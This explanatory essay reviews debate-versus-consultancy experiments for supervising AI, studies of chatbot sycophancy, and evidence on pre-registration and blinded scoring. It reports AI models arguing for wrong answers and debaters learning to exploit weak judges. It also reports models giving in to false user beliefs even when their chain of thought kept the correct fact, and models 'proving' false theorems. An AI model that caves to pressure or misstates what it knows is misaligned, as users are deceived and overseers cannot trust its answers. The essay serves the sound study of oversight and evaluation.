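To measure how much an opposing debater helps, researchers need to know how well judges do without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as that baseline. A single consultant argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask questions.

Consultancy was designed as a worst case of a common training method in which people rate a model's answers. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model may learn to give answers that only sound true. A consultant assigned the wrong answer deliberately tries to make it sound true.

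### Experiments with a hidden story

Early results were discouraging. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, one of debate's inventors, reported on debates between people about tricky physics questions. According to Michael and colleagues, a dishonest debater could make a long argument that both sides knew had a false conclusion, but neither could say which step was wrong.

Two papers by Alicia Parrish and colleagues followed in 2022. Their titles state that single-turn and two-turn debate do not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. The judges could look at the passage for 90 seconds and read short arguments for two possible answers. The arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

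Michael's team was based at New York University, with one author also at Cohere and another also at Anthropic. The team used questions from the same collection but changed the procedure. Judges never saw the science fiction story and relied on the debaters' arguments and short verified quotes. The judges could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they wanted. They were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% of the time with human consultants (p = 0.04).

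That result is only just statistically significant. The percentages correspond to about 130 correct judgments in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. One more correct judgment in the consultancies would have raised the p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if the two procedures were equally good) to about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The team also didn't plan the comparison from the start. It began collecting debates in February 2023, but developed consultancy only in June and added AI debaters in July. By then the group of participants had changed, and those who remained had more practice with debate than with consultancy. The result was still barely significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between judges (p = 0.049).

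Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, and six of them belonged to the research team. Those six could have unintentionally tried harder in debates than in consultancies. But the judges' scores came from an answer key that the team had not written, so the scoring left much less room for bias than it did in the jailbreak tests described earlier.

Besides accuracy, judges were scored on the probability they gave to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1. The average was −0.89 for human debate and −1.24 for human consultancy. Debate was therefore only slightly better than answering 50% at the start, and consultancy was worse, mainly because of the penalty for extra rounds.

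With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement with debate to GPT-4 using evidence poorly and being a bad liar. Judges did better when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). The researchers expected debate to become more useful as models improved. Their explanation came after the result and suited supporters of debate, but others could test it.

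*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did so soon afterwards. Its authors came from University College London, Anthropic and four other organisations. They again hid the story from the judges, but used a newer model that wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the most persuasive.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
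|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| An AI model without the story | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judge more accurate, and more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The explanation by Michael and colleagues predicts both effects.

Khan's team spent five weeks refining the procedure with human judges before the test phase, which gave it many chances to find a favourable design. But it tuned the AI debaters to win, not to make judges accurate. It also selected judges by their explanations and their agreement with one another, without using the answer key, and kept separate questions for the final test. When judges only read the transcript, debate's advantage over consultancy had a p-value of 0.001. If debate made no difference, even the best of ten unreported attempts would have only about a 1% chance of producing a p-value that low. The result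 was weaker when judges could ask questions (p = 0.048).

### Experiments with nothing hidden

A judge who can't see the story will benefit from almost anything that reveals parts of it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) therefore tested AI debaters and weaker AI judges on mathematics, coding, logic and other tasks, often with nothing hidden from the judge. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate still did better than consultancy, but without hidden information it did not consistently do better than asking the judge the question directly, and it could make the judge less accurate.

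A paper that compared debate only with consultancy would have reported a success. If consultancy misleads judges, debate can outperform it without helping them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. Two of the three authors work at Palaestra Research and the third is independent. One AI model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic, so no model was deliberately given a wrong answer to defend.

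The researchers measured success with a score that gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points out of 100 for three of the five pairs of models. For the other two pairs the difference was close to zero, though the researchers say they could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points.

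Elasky and colleagues think two conditions explain why some pairs showed a gain and others did not. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Neither condition held for the two pairs without a gain. When an open model from OpenAI was the judge, the critic's presence seemed to replace the judge's own checking. The judge checked for itself in 82% of the correct verdicts they reviewed from consultancies, but in 31% of those from debates. The researchers call their tests exploratory and their explanation a hypothesis, since five pairs are too few to establish it.

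They also re-judged the transcripts from one of the successful pairs with a stronger judge, simpler instructions, or both, keeping the solutions and arguments the same.

| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge, original instructions | 69 | 83 | 14 |
| Weaker judge, simpler instructions | 77 | 85 | 7 |
| Stronger judge, original instructions | 81 | 84 | 3 |
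| Stronger judge, simpler instructions | 82 | 84 | 2 |

Debate's score hardly changed, but its lead shrank because judges did better in consultancy. The original instructions had told judges to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to devise their own check, which seems to have made the weaker judge reject too many correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues published all four sets of figures, though a less careful team could have published only the 14-point lead. They treat 7 points as the more reliable estimate for the weaker judge.

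Carro's team, based mainly in Argentina, tested whether debate can correct false beliefs. The team wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar technologies, and chose participants so that about half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Five experiments included 507 people. Participants' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% (p = 0.028) after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51% to 49% after consultancy.

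The two groups started ten percentage points apart, so the debate group had more errors to correct. After debate, 53 of 92 final answers were correct (58%), compared with 39 of 80 (49%) after consultancy. If the two procedures worked equally well, a final gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The evidence that the debate group improved is stronger than the evidence that debate works better than consultancy, and 58% is not clearly better than guessing.

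Results for AI judges varied by model. When the researchers gave the models no false beliefs to start with, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which was not statistically significant, and that of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Many of the models probably knew the facts already and had little to gain. Debate significantly helped GPT-5.2, and it also significantly helped two other models when the researchers gave them starting beliefs, so the second half of the paper's title is too sweeping.

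### Debate as a training method

Irving and colleagues wanted to use debate to train AI systems, but most of these experiments tested it only as a way to help a judge. Carro and colleagues report that Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found judges became more accurate when AI debaters were trained by debating themselves. Wells and colleagues (2026) used a weaker AI judge to train debaters, which became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a standard method in which an AI model rates answers. Training with debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets high ratings without doing the task properly.

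The results from Wells and colleagues limit what the other experiments can show. A judge who does well with today's debaters may do much worse once the debaters have learned in training to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Khan and colleagues tested a mild version of this by selecting the most persuasive of several arguments, but they did not train the debaters on the judge's decisions.

### Which design choices go with success?

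The table compares debate directly with consultancy. Elasky and colleagues used a different scoring scale from the others, so their rows show only whether debate helped and roughly how much.

| Experiment | Judges | Was the text hidden? | Debate's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Yes | 10 |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | People | Yes | −2 |
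| Khan and colleagues | People | Yes | 10 |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | Yes | 22 |
| Elasky and colleagues, three pairs | AI | No | 14 to 16 |
| Elasky and colleagues, two pairs | AI | No | 0 to 1 |
| Carro and colleagues | People | No | 9 |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | AI | No | 2 |

Debate's advantage over consultancy is better explained by whether the debaters know or notice something the judge doesn't, and can use it well, than by whether the text is hidden. Hiding the text is neither necessary nor sufficient for debate to do better. It does guarantee that the debaters know more than the judge. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a critic that was better than the judge at finding mistakes had a similar advantage. In 2023, GPT-4 had the story but used it poorly.

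Hidden text makes it harder to say why debate works. When Khan's team varied what the debaters could show an AI judge, accuracy was highest with verified quotes alone, lower with quotes and arguments together, and lowest with arguments alone. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the quotes, while the arguments gave the dishonest debater more room to mislead. Much of the gain in these experiments may therefore come from having two debaters search a text for quotes that support opposite answers. That could help someone checking a long contract, but it would help less with questions that no quote can settle.

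Michael and colleagues suggested that longer debates and questions from the judge might explain why they succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had not. Later experiments don't support this. Khan's human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and extra rounds did not help the AI judge. The title of the paper by Elasky and colleagues credits debate, but the gain came from a single critique, which worked as well as a full debate with rebuttals.

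The number of rounds can still affect the comparison. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds made their AI judge more accurate with consultants but not with debaters. They had a sensible reason for choosing three rounds, since debaters needed that many to criticise each other and reply. With six rounds, debate's lead with the AI judge would probably have been smaller.

Consultancy may be a weak baseline for debate, like an underdosed comparison drug in a trial. In the study by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, which implies that judges were right about 60% of the time with dishonest consultants and 88% with honest ones. Many real advisers are right at least 87% of the time. If consultants had argued for the right answer in 87% of sessions instead of half, judges would have been as accurate with consultancy as with debate, assuming that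 they trusted consultants no more than before.

The choice is easier to defend if the aim is to catch an AI system that deceives its users. Judges' performance when the adviser is lying is then what matters, and the fair comparison is 84% against 60%. The gains that Elasky and colleagues found also did not depend on making anyone lie. Readers should still look for the judge's unaided accuracy, which Khan and colleagues reported. Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate.

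Researchers fixed few of these choices in advance, as far as their papers show. Michael's team settled the rules of debate in pilot trials but added the comparison partway through. Carro's team calculated beforehand that it needed at least 200 participants. This guards against ending the study when the results look favourable, but it does not fix the measures and analysis as pre-registration would.

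### Do the results follow the authors' interests?

The researchers in these studies had an interest in debate much like a psychotherapist's in a favourite therapy, although none of them was selling debate. People who have spent years on a method would like it to work, and AI companies would benefit from any reliable way to supervise their models.

Several researchers have published both successes and failures of debate, which is evidence that that interest does not determine the results. Samuel Bowman co-wrote both of the 2022 papers that found no gain, and he also helped to report the mixed results of 2023 and the success of 2024. Ethan Perez co-wrote one of the 2022 papers and the 2024 success. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who worked with Irving on the theory of debate, also co-wrote the 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues, which found little benefit when nothing was hidden from the judge. Christiano,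 who helped to invent debate, later helped to report one of its most serious problems.

The authors' interests were much the same across these papers, so they can't explain why some found a gain and others did not. The papers did differ in design and in the skill of the debaters. Publishing the failures also lets readers see how many attempts came before a success, apart from any failures that remain unpublished. Readers usually can't see this for a company's safety tests.

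Bias could still affect which designs researchers try next. Supporters have a reason to change the procedure and test again after a failure, but less reason to look for a design in which the gain disappears after a success. Michael and colleagues made at least three changes at once after the 2022 failures: they hid the whole text, removed the limit on rounds and let judges ask questions. Each change had a plausible justification, and engineers normally improve a method after it fails. But their success showed only that debate could help under those conditions, and readers needed later experiments to learn which changes mattered.

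The papers' wording is less balanced than their data. The abstract by Michael and colleagues gives the 84% and 74% for human experts but omits the 78% and 80% for AI, although the method is meant for AI. It mentions the AI debaters only as evidence that debate improves with skill. The introduction does say plainly that they found no difference between AI debate and AI consultancy. Elasky and colleagues put the gain in their title and the two null results in their abstract. Someone who read only the titles would think debate had a better record than it does.

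These experiments also come from a small field in which groups share people, questions and software. The successes of 2023 and 2024 used the same collection of reading questions. Elasky and colleagues built on code first written by Samuel Arnesen, and they thank Michael for conversations. Their paper and the one by Carro and colleagues share no authors with the earlier successes, so they are the closest to an outside check among these studies. Both found that debate sometimes helps, but neither repeated an earlier experiment exactly. An independent team could rerun the human comparison by Michael and colleagues, with several hundred sessions of each kind and no researchers among the judges, to test whether the ten-point gap was partly luck.

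## What does it show when an author reports that chatbots failed to refute an idea?

An author who asks chatbots to refute her theory can keep answering their objections until they produce no more, then report that leading AI models conceded.

These concessions are weak evidence because chatbots are prone to sycophancy, meaning they tend to agree with the user whatever the merits. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a 2025 post by eggsyntax on the forum LessWrong, addresses people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. Its warning signs include a conversation of more than eight turns, a chatbot with its memory switched on, and praise for the author as well as the idea. Eggsyntax believes that far more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs, but gives no count. LessWrong gets so many of these submissions that one of its standard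 reasons for rejection is that the writer seems to be in an "LLM sycophancy trap".

In the post, eggsyntax is sympathetic to these authors and accepts that a chatbot's involvement is no reason to dismiss an idea. One reader later described recognising their own project in the list and feeling humiliated, but half-believing that the warning did not apply because the AI had only helped to organise the reasoning. None of the experts this reader had contacted replied.

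### How often do chatbots give in?

Researchers measure sycophancy by challenging a model's answers to questions they can grade. In the FlipFlop experiment, reported in *Are You Sure?* (2023), they challenged each answer once. The most effective wording of the challenge lowered accuracy almost three times as much as the least effective. Models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so a change was some evidence that the first answer was wrong.

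In SycEval, Fanous and colleagues (2025) used mathematical and medical questions and four levels of rebuttal. *FIGS* (2026) describes these as a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, a justification and a made-up citation, each added to the ones before. The overall sycophancy rate was about 58%, according to *PARROT* (2025), but most of the changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. The 58% alone therefore overstates how often pressure does harm. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reuses the test but focuses on changes from right to wrong.

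An author defending a theory usually keeps arguing for many turns. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used 100 questions that contained a false assumption. An AI model played a user who held a false belief, never backed down and made a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns.

| Model | Missed the false assumption at first | Gave in by turn 5 | Gave in by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
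| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

The last two columns include the questions the model got wrong at the start. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained for 11 turns that they detect metal, then agreed with the user. Its chain of thought had described agreeing as a lie and included a planned correction, which the reply left out. Among the concessions the researchers could examine, the chain of thought still contained the correct fact in 83% of those from DeepSeek and Gemini and in half of those from Claude.

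People who build sycophancy tests benefit from dramatic failure rates, but Tang and colleagues used a strict definition, counting a model as giving in only if it asserted the false belief in its own voice as generally true. A human annotator agreed with their LLM judge on 88 of 100 verdicts. The simulated user was probably more stubborn than most people, though perhaps not more stubborn than someone defending years of work. By turn 5, DeepSeek had given in 50% of the time when the user adapted to its replies, compared with 20% when the user followed a fixed script.

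### The author as referee

In the debate experiments, someone other than the debaters was the judge. An author who argues with a chatbot also judges the debate, because she decides which objections matter, whether she has answered them, when to stop and which transcript to publish. If she stops as soon as the model agrees, the conversation will always end in a concession. She can also run several sessions and publish only one that ended in a concession, which weakens the evidence just as a company's hidden repeat tests do.

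The way she presents the idea matters too. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) paired conflicting answers to multiple-choice questions and used one answer to challenge the other. According to *Sweet Talkers* (2026), models in that study were significantly more sycophantic when the challenge came as feedback in a conversation than when they had to evaluate the answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that SycEval also found more agreement when users stated their view in the first message. An author who opens with "here is my theory" and then argues for it is both stating her view in the first message and challenging the model in conversation.

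### Concessions with different meanings

When a user objects, some models reconsider their answer and others give in. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 short exchanges with 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They repeated each exchange without the objection, since a model may change its answer just because someone asks again.

On 240 moral questions, Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers under pressure. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user questioned the answer without taking a side. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten of the models, susceptibility to one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other. An author could therefore get more concessions by changing either the chatbot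 or the style of argument.

Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, where they could check whether a changed answer was an improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when the user disagreed, and it gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing new calculations, and it gave up right answers 16 percentage points more often than wrong ones. A concession from Sonnet was therefore evidence that the user was right, while one from Haiku was weak evidence that the user was wrong.

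A model can rarely check a new theory by redoing a calculation. Models may also be easiest to sway on this kind of question. On the moral questions, the effect of pressure was nearly 40 points larger when a model's answers had varied before anyone objected than when they had all agreed.

### Why four chatbots may be little better than one

The same verdict from several chatbots is weaker evidence than the same verdict from several independent reviewers, because developers train the models on overlapping text. If the decisive objection is missing from that text, or is hard to work out, all the models may miss it.

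Models seem more likely to accept false statements when the problems are harder. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 504 competition problems so that each asked for a proof of something false. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad checked the alterations. GPT-5 did best of the ten models but "proved" 29% of the false statements, while DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70%. Among the problems that originally called for a proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it could not. Instructing DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before proving it cut its overall rate by about half.

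*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a newer test that used 87 false statements made from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 72% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-5.4, 16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% each for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, and under 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Even if the last four models erred independently, all four would claim to prove the same false statement about 59% of the time.

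Both tests involve asking for a proof, which probably encourages agreement more than asking for objections would. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also suggests that newer models may be much harder to fool.

Extra chatbots add much less evidence when they share the same mistakes. Suppose each of five chatbots concedes to 90% of right ideas and 60% of wrong ones. One concession then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of the idea, and five independent concessions would have a ratio of about 7.6. If the chatbots always make the same mistakes, five concessions together still have a ratio of only 1.5.

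### Attacking other ideas in the same way

In the sycophancy experiments, researchers could tell good concessions from bad ones because they knew the right answers. An author doesn't know whether her theory is right, but she can test how chatbots respond to ideas that experts have already accepted or rejected.

1. She writes up the theory as a specific claim, in a document that doesn't reveal whose it is. Eggsyntax recommends this because chatbots often validate work that users present as their own. She also decides how much weight to give the result before she sees it.
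2. She prepares three more documents of similar length and style. One argues for the negation of her theory, one for an idea that experts know to be wrong, and one for an unfamiliar idea that they know to be right.
3. She gives each document to the chatbots in fresh sessions, with memory and personalisation off. Every session uses the same request for objections and the same number of replies. Another person or an AI model writes the replies, because she would probably defend her own theory harder than the others.
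4. She sets the number of sessions in advance, then logs and counts all of them, including any that she abandons.
5. An outside expert chooses the known-wrong and known-right ideas and judges whether the replies really answered the objections.

If the known-wrong idea is one that chatbots easily recognise, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, their concessions to the author's theory would look more impressive than they are. A better control is a little-known, sound argument changed so that one step is broken, like the altered problems in *BrokenMath*. For the negation, the document should defend a specific rival theory that could not be true if the author's were, because "This theory is false" is too vague to attack.

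Including an idea known to be right guards against chatbots that reject everything. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a small model to spot false mathematical statements. Its score on a test of only false statements rose from 40% to 87%. But when they gave it 200 true and 200 false statements, it rejected 51.5% of the true ones as well as 79% of the false ones. Two of the three researchers work for a company, FLock.io, and the paper itself reports this weakness.

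A chatbot is a risky substitute for the outside expert. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, human graders gave Claude Opus 4.6's solutions to olympiad problems 47% of the marks. GPT-5.4 gave them the same score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66%.

### A worked example

Suppose an author has a theory about why economies slow down. She follows the procedure with four chatbots, runs 20 sessions on each document, and gets these hypothetical results.

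| Document | Sessions in which the chatbot conceded |
|---|---|
| The author's theory | 16 of 20 |
| A rival theory that contradicts it | 14 of 20 |
| An idea known to be wrong | 16 of 20 |
| An idea known to be right | 17 of 20 |

If she left out the last three rows, she could truthfully report that leading chatbots conceded in 80% of sessions. But they conceded just as often to the known-wrong idea, and usually to the rival theory too, although the two theories cannot both be right.

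In the controls, chatbots conceded in 85% of sessions on the right idea and 80% on the wrong one, which gives a rough likelihood ratio of about 1.06 for a concession. A reader who thought the theory had a 50% chance of being right should now put that chance at just under 52%, and the difference could easily be noise.

If the chatbots had conceded to the wrong idea in only 4 of 20 sessions, the ratio would have been 4.25, enough to raise the reader's belief from 50% to 81%. Even then, the reader shouldn't multiply by 4.25 again for each of the 16 concessions, because the sessions used the same theory and the same few chatbots. Twenty sessions are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, because 4 in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. The wrong idea may also have been unusually easy to spot, so several wrong ideas would make a better control than one.

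### What the objections are good for

A chatbot's objections can be useful even if its concessions are worthless. If it points out that the author's main equation adds a growth rate to a sum of money, anyone can check this, and the equation remains wrong even if the chatbot later accepts her excuse for it. If the chatbot names an earlier paper with the same idea, she can look it up.

The author should keep the objections that the chatbot dropped as well as those it maintained. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, models often gave in even though their chain of thought still contained the correct fact, so a dropped objection may have been a good one.

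Chatbots also raise bad objections, as when the trained model rejected true statements, so a chatbot's criticism doesn't refute a theory either. Eggsyntax warns authors not to take a critical answer back to the chatbot that helped them, because it will probably persuade them that the criticism is wrong. The new chatbot that gave the criticism may also start to agree with them in a long discussion.

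An author could publish every distinct objection with her answer, mark the objections that made her change the theory, and attach the full logs. Readers who know the subject could then judge the answers themselves, whether or not the chatbots accepted them.

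## What do pre-registration and blinded scoring correct?

The author with the economic theory chose the number of chatbot sessions before she ran any and had somebody else judge the replies. Researchers in other fields have turned both precautions into standard methods. Pre-registration means publishing the hypotheses, measures and analysis plan with a time stamp before collecting any data. Blinded scoring means that the person or program scoring an output has no information about which system or condition produced it.

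The firm that sells a chatbot to banks could use both methods. It would post a dated plan on a public registry, promising one run of 300 listed prompts against a named version of the chatbot, with one try per prompt and success defined as complete, usable instructions. The firm could still secretly run the test four times and publish only the run with 9 successes, but it would then be lying about following its plan rather than just omitting the other runs. To blind the scoring, it would mix the chatbot's answers with those of an older version, remove anything that identifies either version, and give them to a scorer who can't tell which answers count against the product on sale.

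| Where bias can enter | Effect of pre-registration | Effect of blinded scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | Makes the choice public but does not improve it | None |
| Effort | Fixes the number of tries, possibly at too low a number | None |
| Scoring | Fixes the rule | Stops the scorer applying the rule more kindly to one side |
| Selection of runs | Commits the tester to a number of runs | None |
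| Wording | Gives readers a plan to compare with the headline | None |

Registration also helps honest companies. In the earlier safety filter example, a company tested only once, but a reader's belief was 12 percentage points lower because she suspected hidden repeats. If the company registers a single test, and she trusts it not to lie about that, her belief regains those 12 points.

### Heart trials before and after registration

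*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

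In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some other measure of heart disease. If the researchers had not declared a main outcome in advance, they could have presented that measure as the main one, and the success rate might have stayed close to its old level.

The comparison is observational, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Registration began for all the trials at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for two alternatives. Researchers compared treatments with a placebo about as often in both periods, and drug companies contributed to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more common. But routine heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved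 in designing trials.

A change in what the trials measured doesn't explain the drop either. By a rough count from the paper's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured things like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. A drug can often change these more easily than it can prevent deaths. But successes also fell among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

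Comparisons of registered and unregistered trials from the same period are also observational, and their results are mixed. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable main results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that reports of registered trials of new cancer drugs favoured the drug at least as often as reports of unregistered ones. One possible reason given in the paper is that researchers were quicker to register trials they expected to succeed.

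### Publishing before the results are known

A registry does not stop authors from withholding a disappointing study or editors from rejecting it. Some journals therefore offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers, looking at the first hypothesis in each. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

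If the ordinary papers tested hypotheses as promising as those in registered reports, and differed only in leaving failures unpublished, 44 of every 100 studies would succeed. Psychologists would then have to leave about 54 of the 56 failures unpublished to reach a 96% success rate. That seems too many, so some authors probably also turned failures into successes through their choice of analysis. Scheel and colleagues consider both explanations plausible. But authors may prefer registered reports for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap without any bias.

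### Outcomes that changed after registration

Registration works only if somebody compares the report with the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any changes.

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy. Authors correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying these were new, an average of more than five per trial.

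The 87% includes minor discrepancies. Thirteen trials (19%) had a planned main outcome that the authors never reported. Goldacre and colleagues counted any openly declared change as correct, since researchers often have good reasons to change a plan, and they did not try to judge motives. They cite an earlier review of 27 studies, eight of which had checked whether changed outcomes favoured significant results. The changes did so in about half of the trials.

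The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *JAMA* rejected every letter, as did the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which replied that it used its own judgment to decide which outcomes to report.

These researchers were campaigning for better reporting, so they had an interest in finding mistakes. But they posted their working for every trial, where the trial's authors could dispute it. They knew of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies they identified. They also disclosed that they had added two outcomes to their own plan.

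A journal editor can require a paper to report its registered outcomes. An AI developer publishes its own system card, so nobody checks the card against a pre-registered plan unless an outsider chooses to.

### Assessors who know who got the treatment

The evidence for blinding is stronger because it includes direct comparisons. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, so differences between drugs, patients or sponsors can't explain the gap between the two sets of judgments.

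*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that when assessors made subjective yes-or-no judgments, knowing who had received the treatment made the odds ratio look 36% more favourable to it on average (interval 4% to 57%). When they judged how soon something had happened to a patient, the figure was 27%. Each estimate comes from a single study. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* gives a range of 27% to 68% across earlier reviews, depending on the type of outcome.

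Unblinded assessors seem to have scored treated patients too generously rather than scoring the others too harshly, according to *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile*. They may have done this in good faith, seeing an improvement because they expected one.

Blinding matters less when outcomes require little judgment. In four studies that combined subjective outcomes with objective ones such as death, blinded and unblinded assessment gave almost the same results on average. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* also found no difference across 858 trials, even for subjective harms. These studies compared different trials, so they are weaker evidence than Hróbjartsson's. But the result for harms is a reason to be cautious about applying his figures to the harms that system cards report.

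Scoring a model's answer to a multiple-choice question takes no judgment, but deciding whether an answer would be of real use to a poisoner takes a lot, and the scorer may work for the company that made the model.

### Registered tests of AI

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes pre-registration as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. One exception is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial of whether AI models helped novices to carry out laboratory work that could be misused. Its main result was null, which suits AI developers, who want evidence that their models give little help with biological weapons. Without registration, a researcher who wanted to reassure the public could have picked the least sensitive of several measures.

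According to the paper, its authors pre-registered the trial, used independent adjudicators, and registered their statistical analysis plan before unblinding, when the analysts learn which participants were in which group. Even if they had already seen some data, they could not have chosen the analysis based on the difference it produced between the groups. A sceptical reader would still need to check the published outcomes against the registry, as Goldacre's team did for medical trials.

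Gringras's own study is a larger example, with 60,112 scored answers from six models. He tested whether safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, software that gives it extra instructions, splits up its tasks or prompts it to revise its work. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether models refused the right requests. Before collecting the data, he registered his hypotheses, scoring rules and main statistical methods.

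| How the model was used | Safe answers | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, with no scaffold | 75.9% | |
| Reasoning in steps, with simple tools | 75.1% | −0.8 |
| With a second copy of the model as critic | 75.0% | −0.8 |
| Splitting the question into parts and combining the answers (map-reduce) | 68.6% | −7.3 |

With this many answers, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, and both of the 0.8-point drops were. Gringras had therefore registered an equivalence margin of ±2 points, the smallest change he thought could affect a decision to deploy a model. He would count a scaffold as equivalent to direct use only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lay within that margin. The intervals were −1.19 to −0.30 for step-by-step reasoning and −1.37 to −0.28 for the critic, so he could conclude that both effects were probably real but too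 small to matter.

If Gringras had been free to set the margin afterwards, he could have chosen his conclusion, because both scaffolds pass with a 2-point margin and fail with a 1-point margin. The averages also hide differences between the tests. When he looked at each scaffold on each of the four tests separately, only 4 of the 12 comparisons met the 2-point margin.

### Twenty-nine choices

Gringras also registered a list of 29 choices that an analyst of such data has to make. They include which model acts as the judge, how much of a long answer the judge sees, and which statistical model to use. If each choice had only two options, there would be more than 500 million ways to analyse the same answers.

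To find out how much these choices mattered, he repeated the analysis in many versions, a method called a specification curve. He first varied three of the choices, which gave 18 versions, and map-reduce made the models look significantly less safe in all of them. He then varied nine choices. Map-reduce appeared in 256 of the resulting versions and made the models look significantly less safe in 233 of them.

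The result for the critic was much less stable. The critic slightly reduced safety in the main analysis but significantly improved it in about three-quarters of the versions in the wider set. Someone selling a product with a built-in critic could have picked one of those versions and reported it truthfully.

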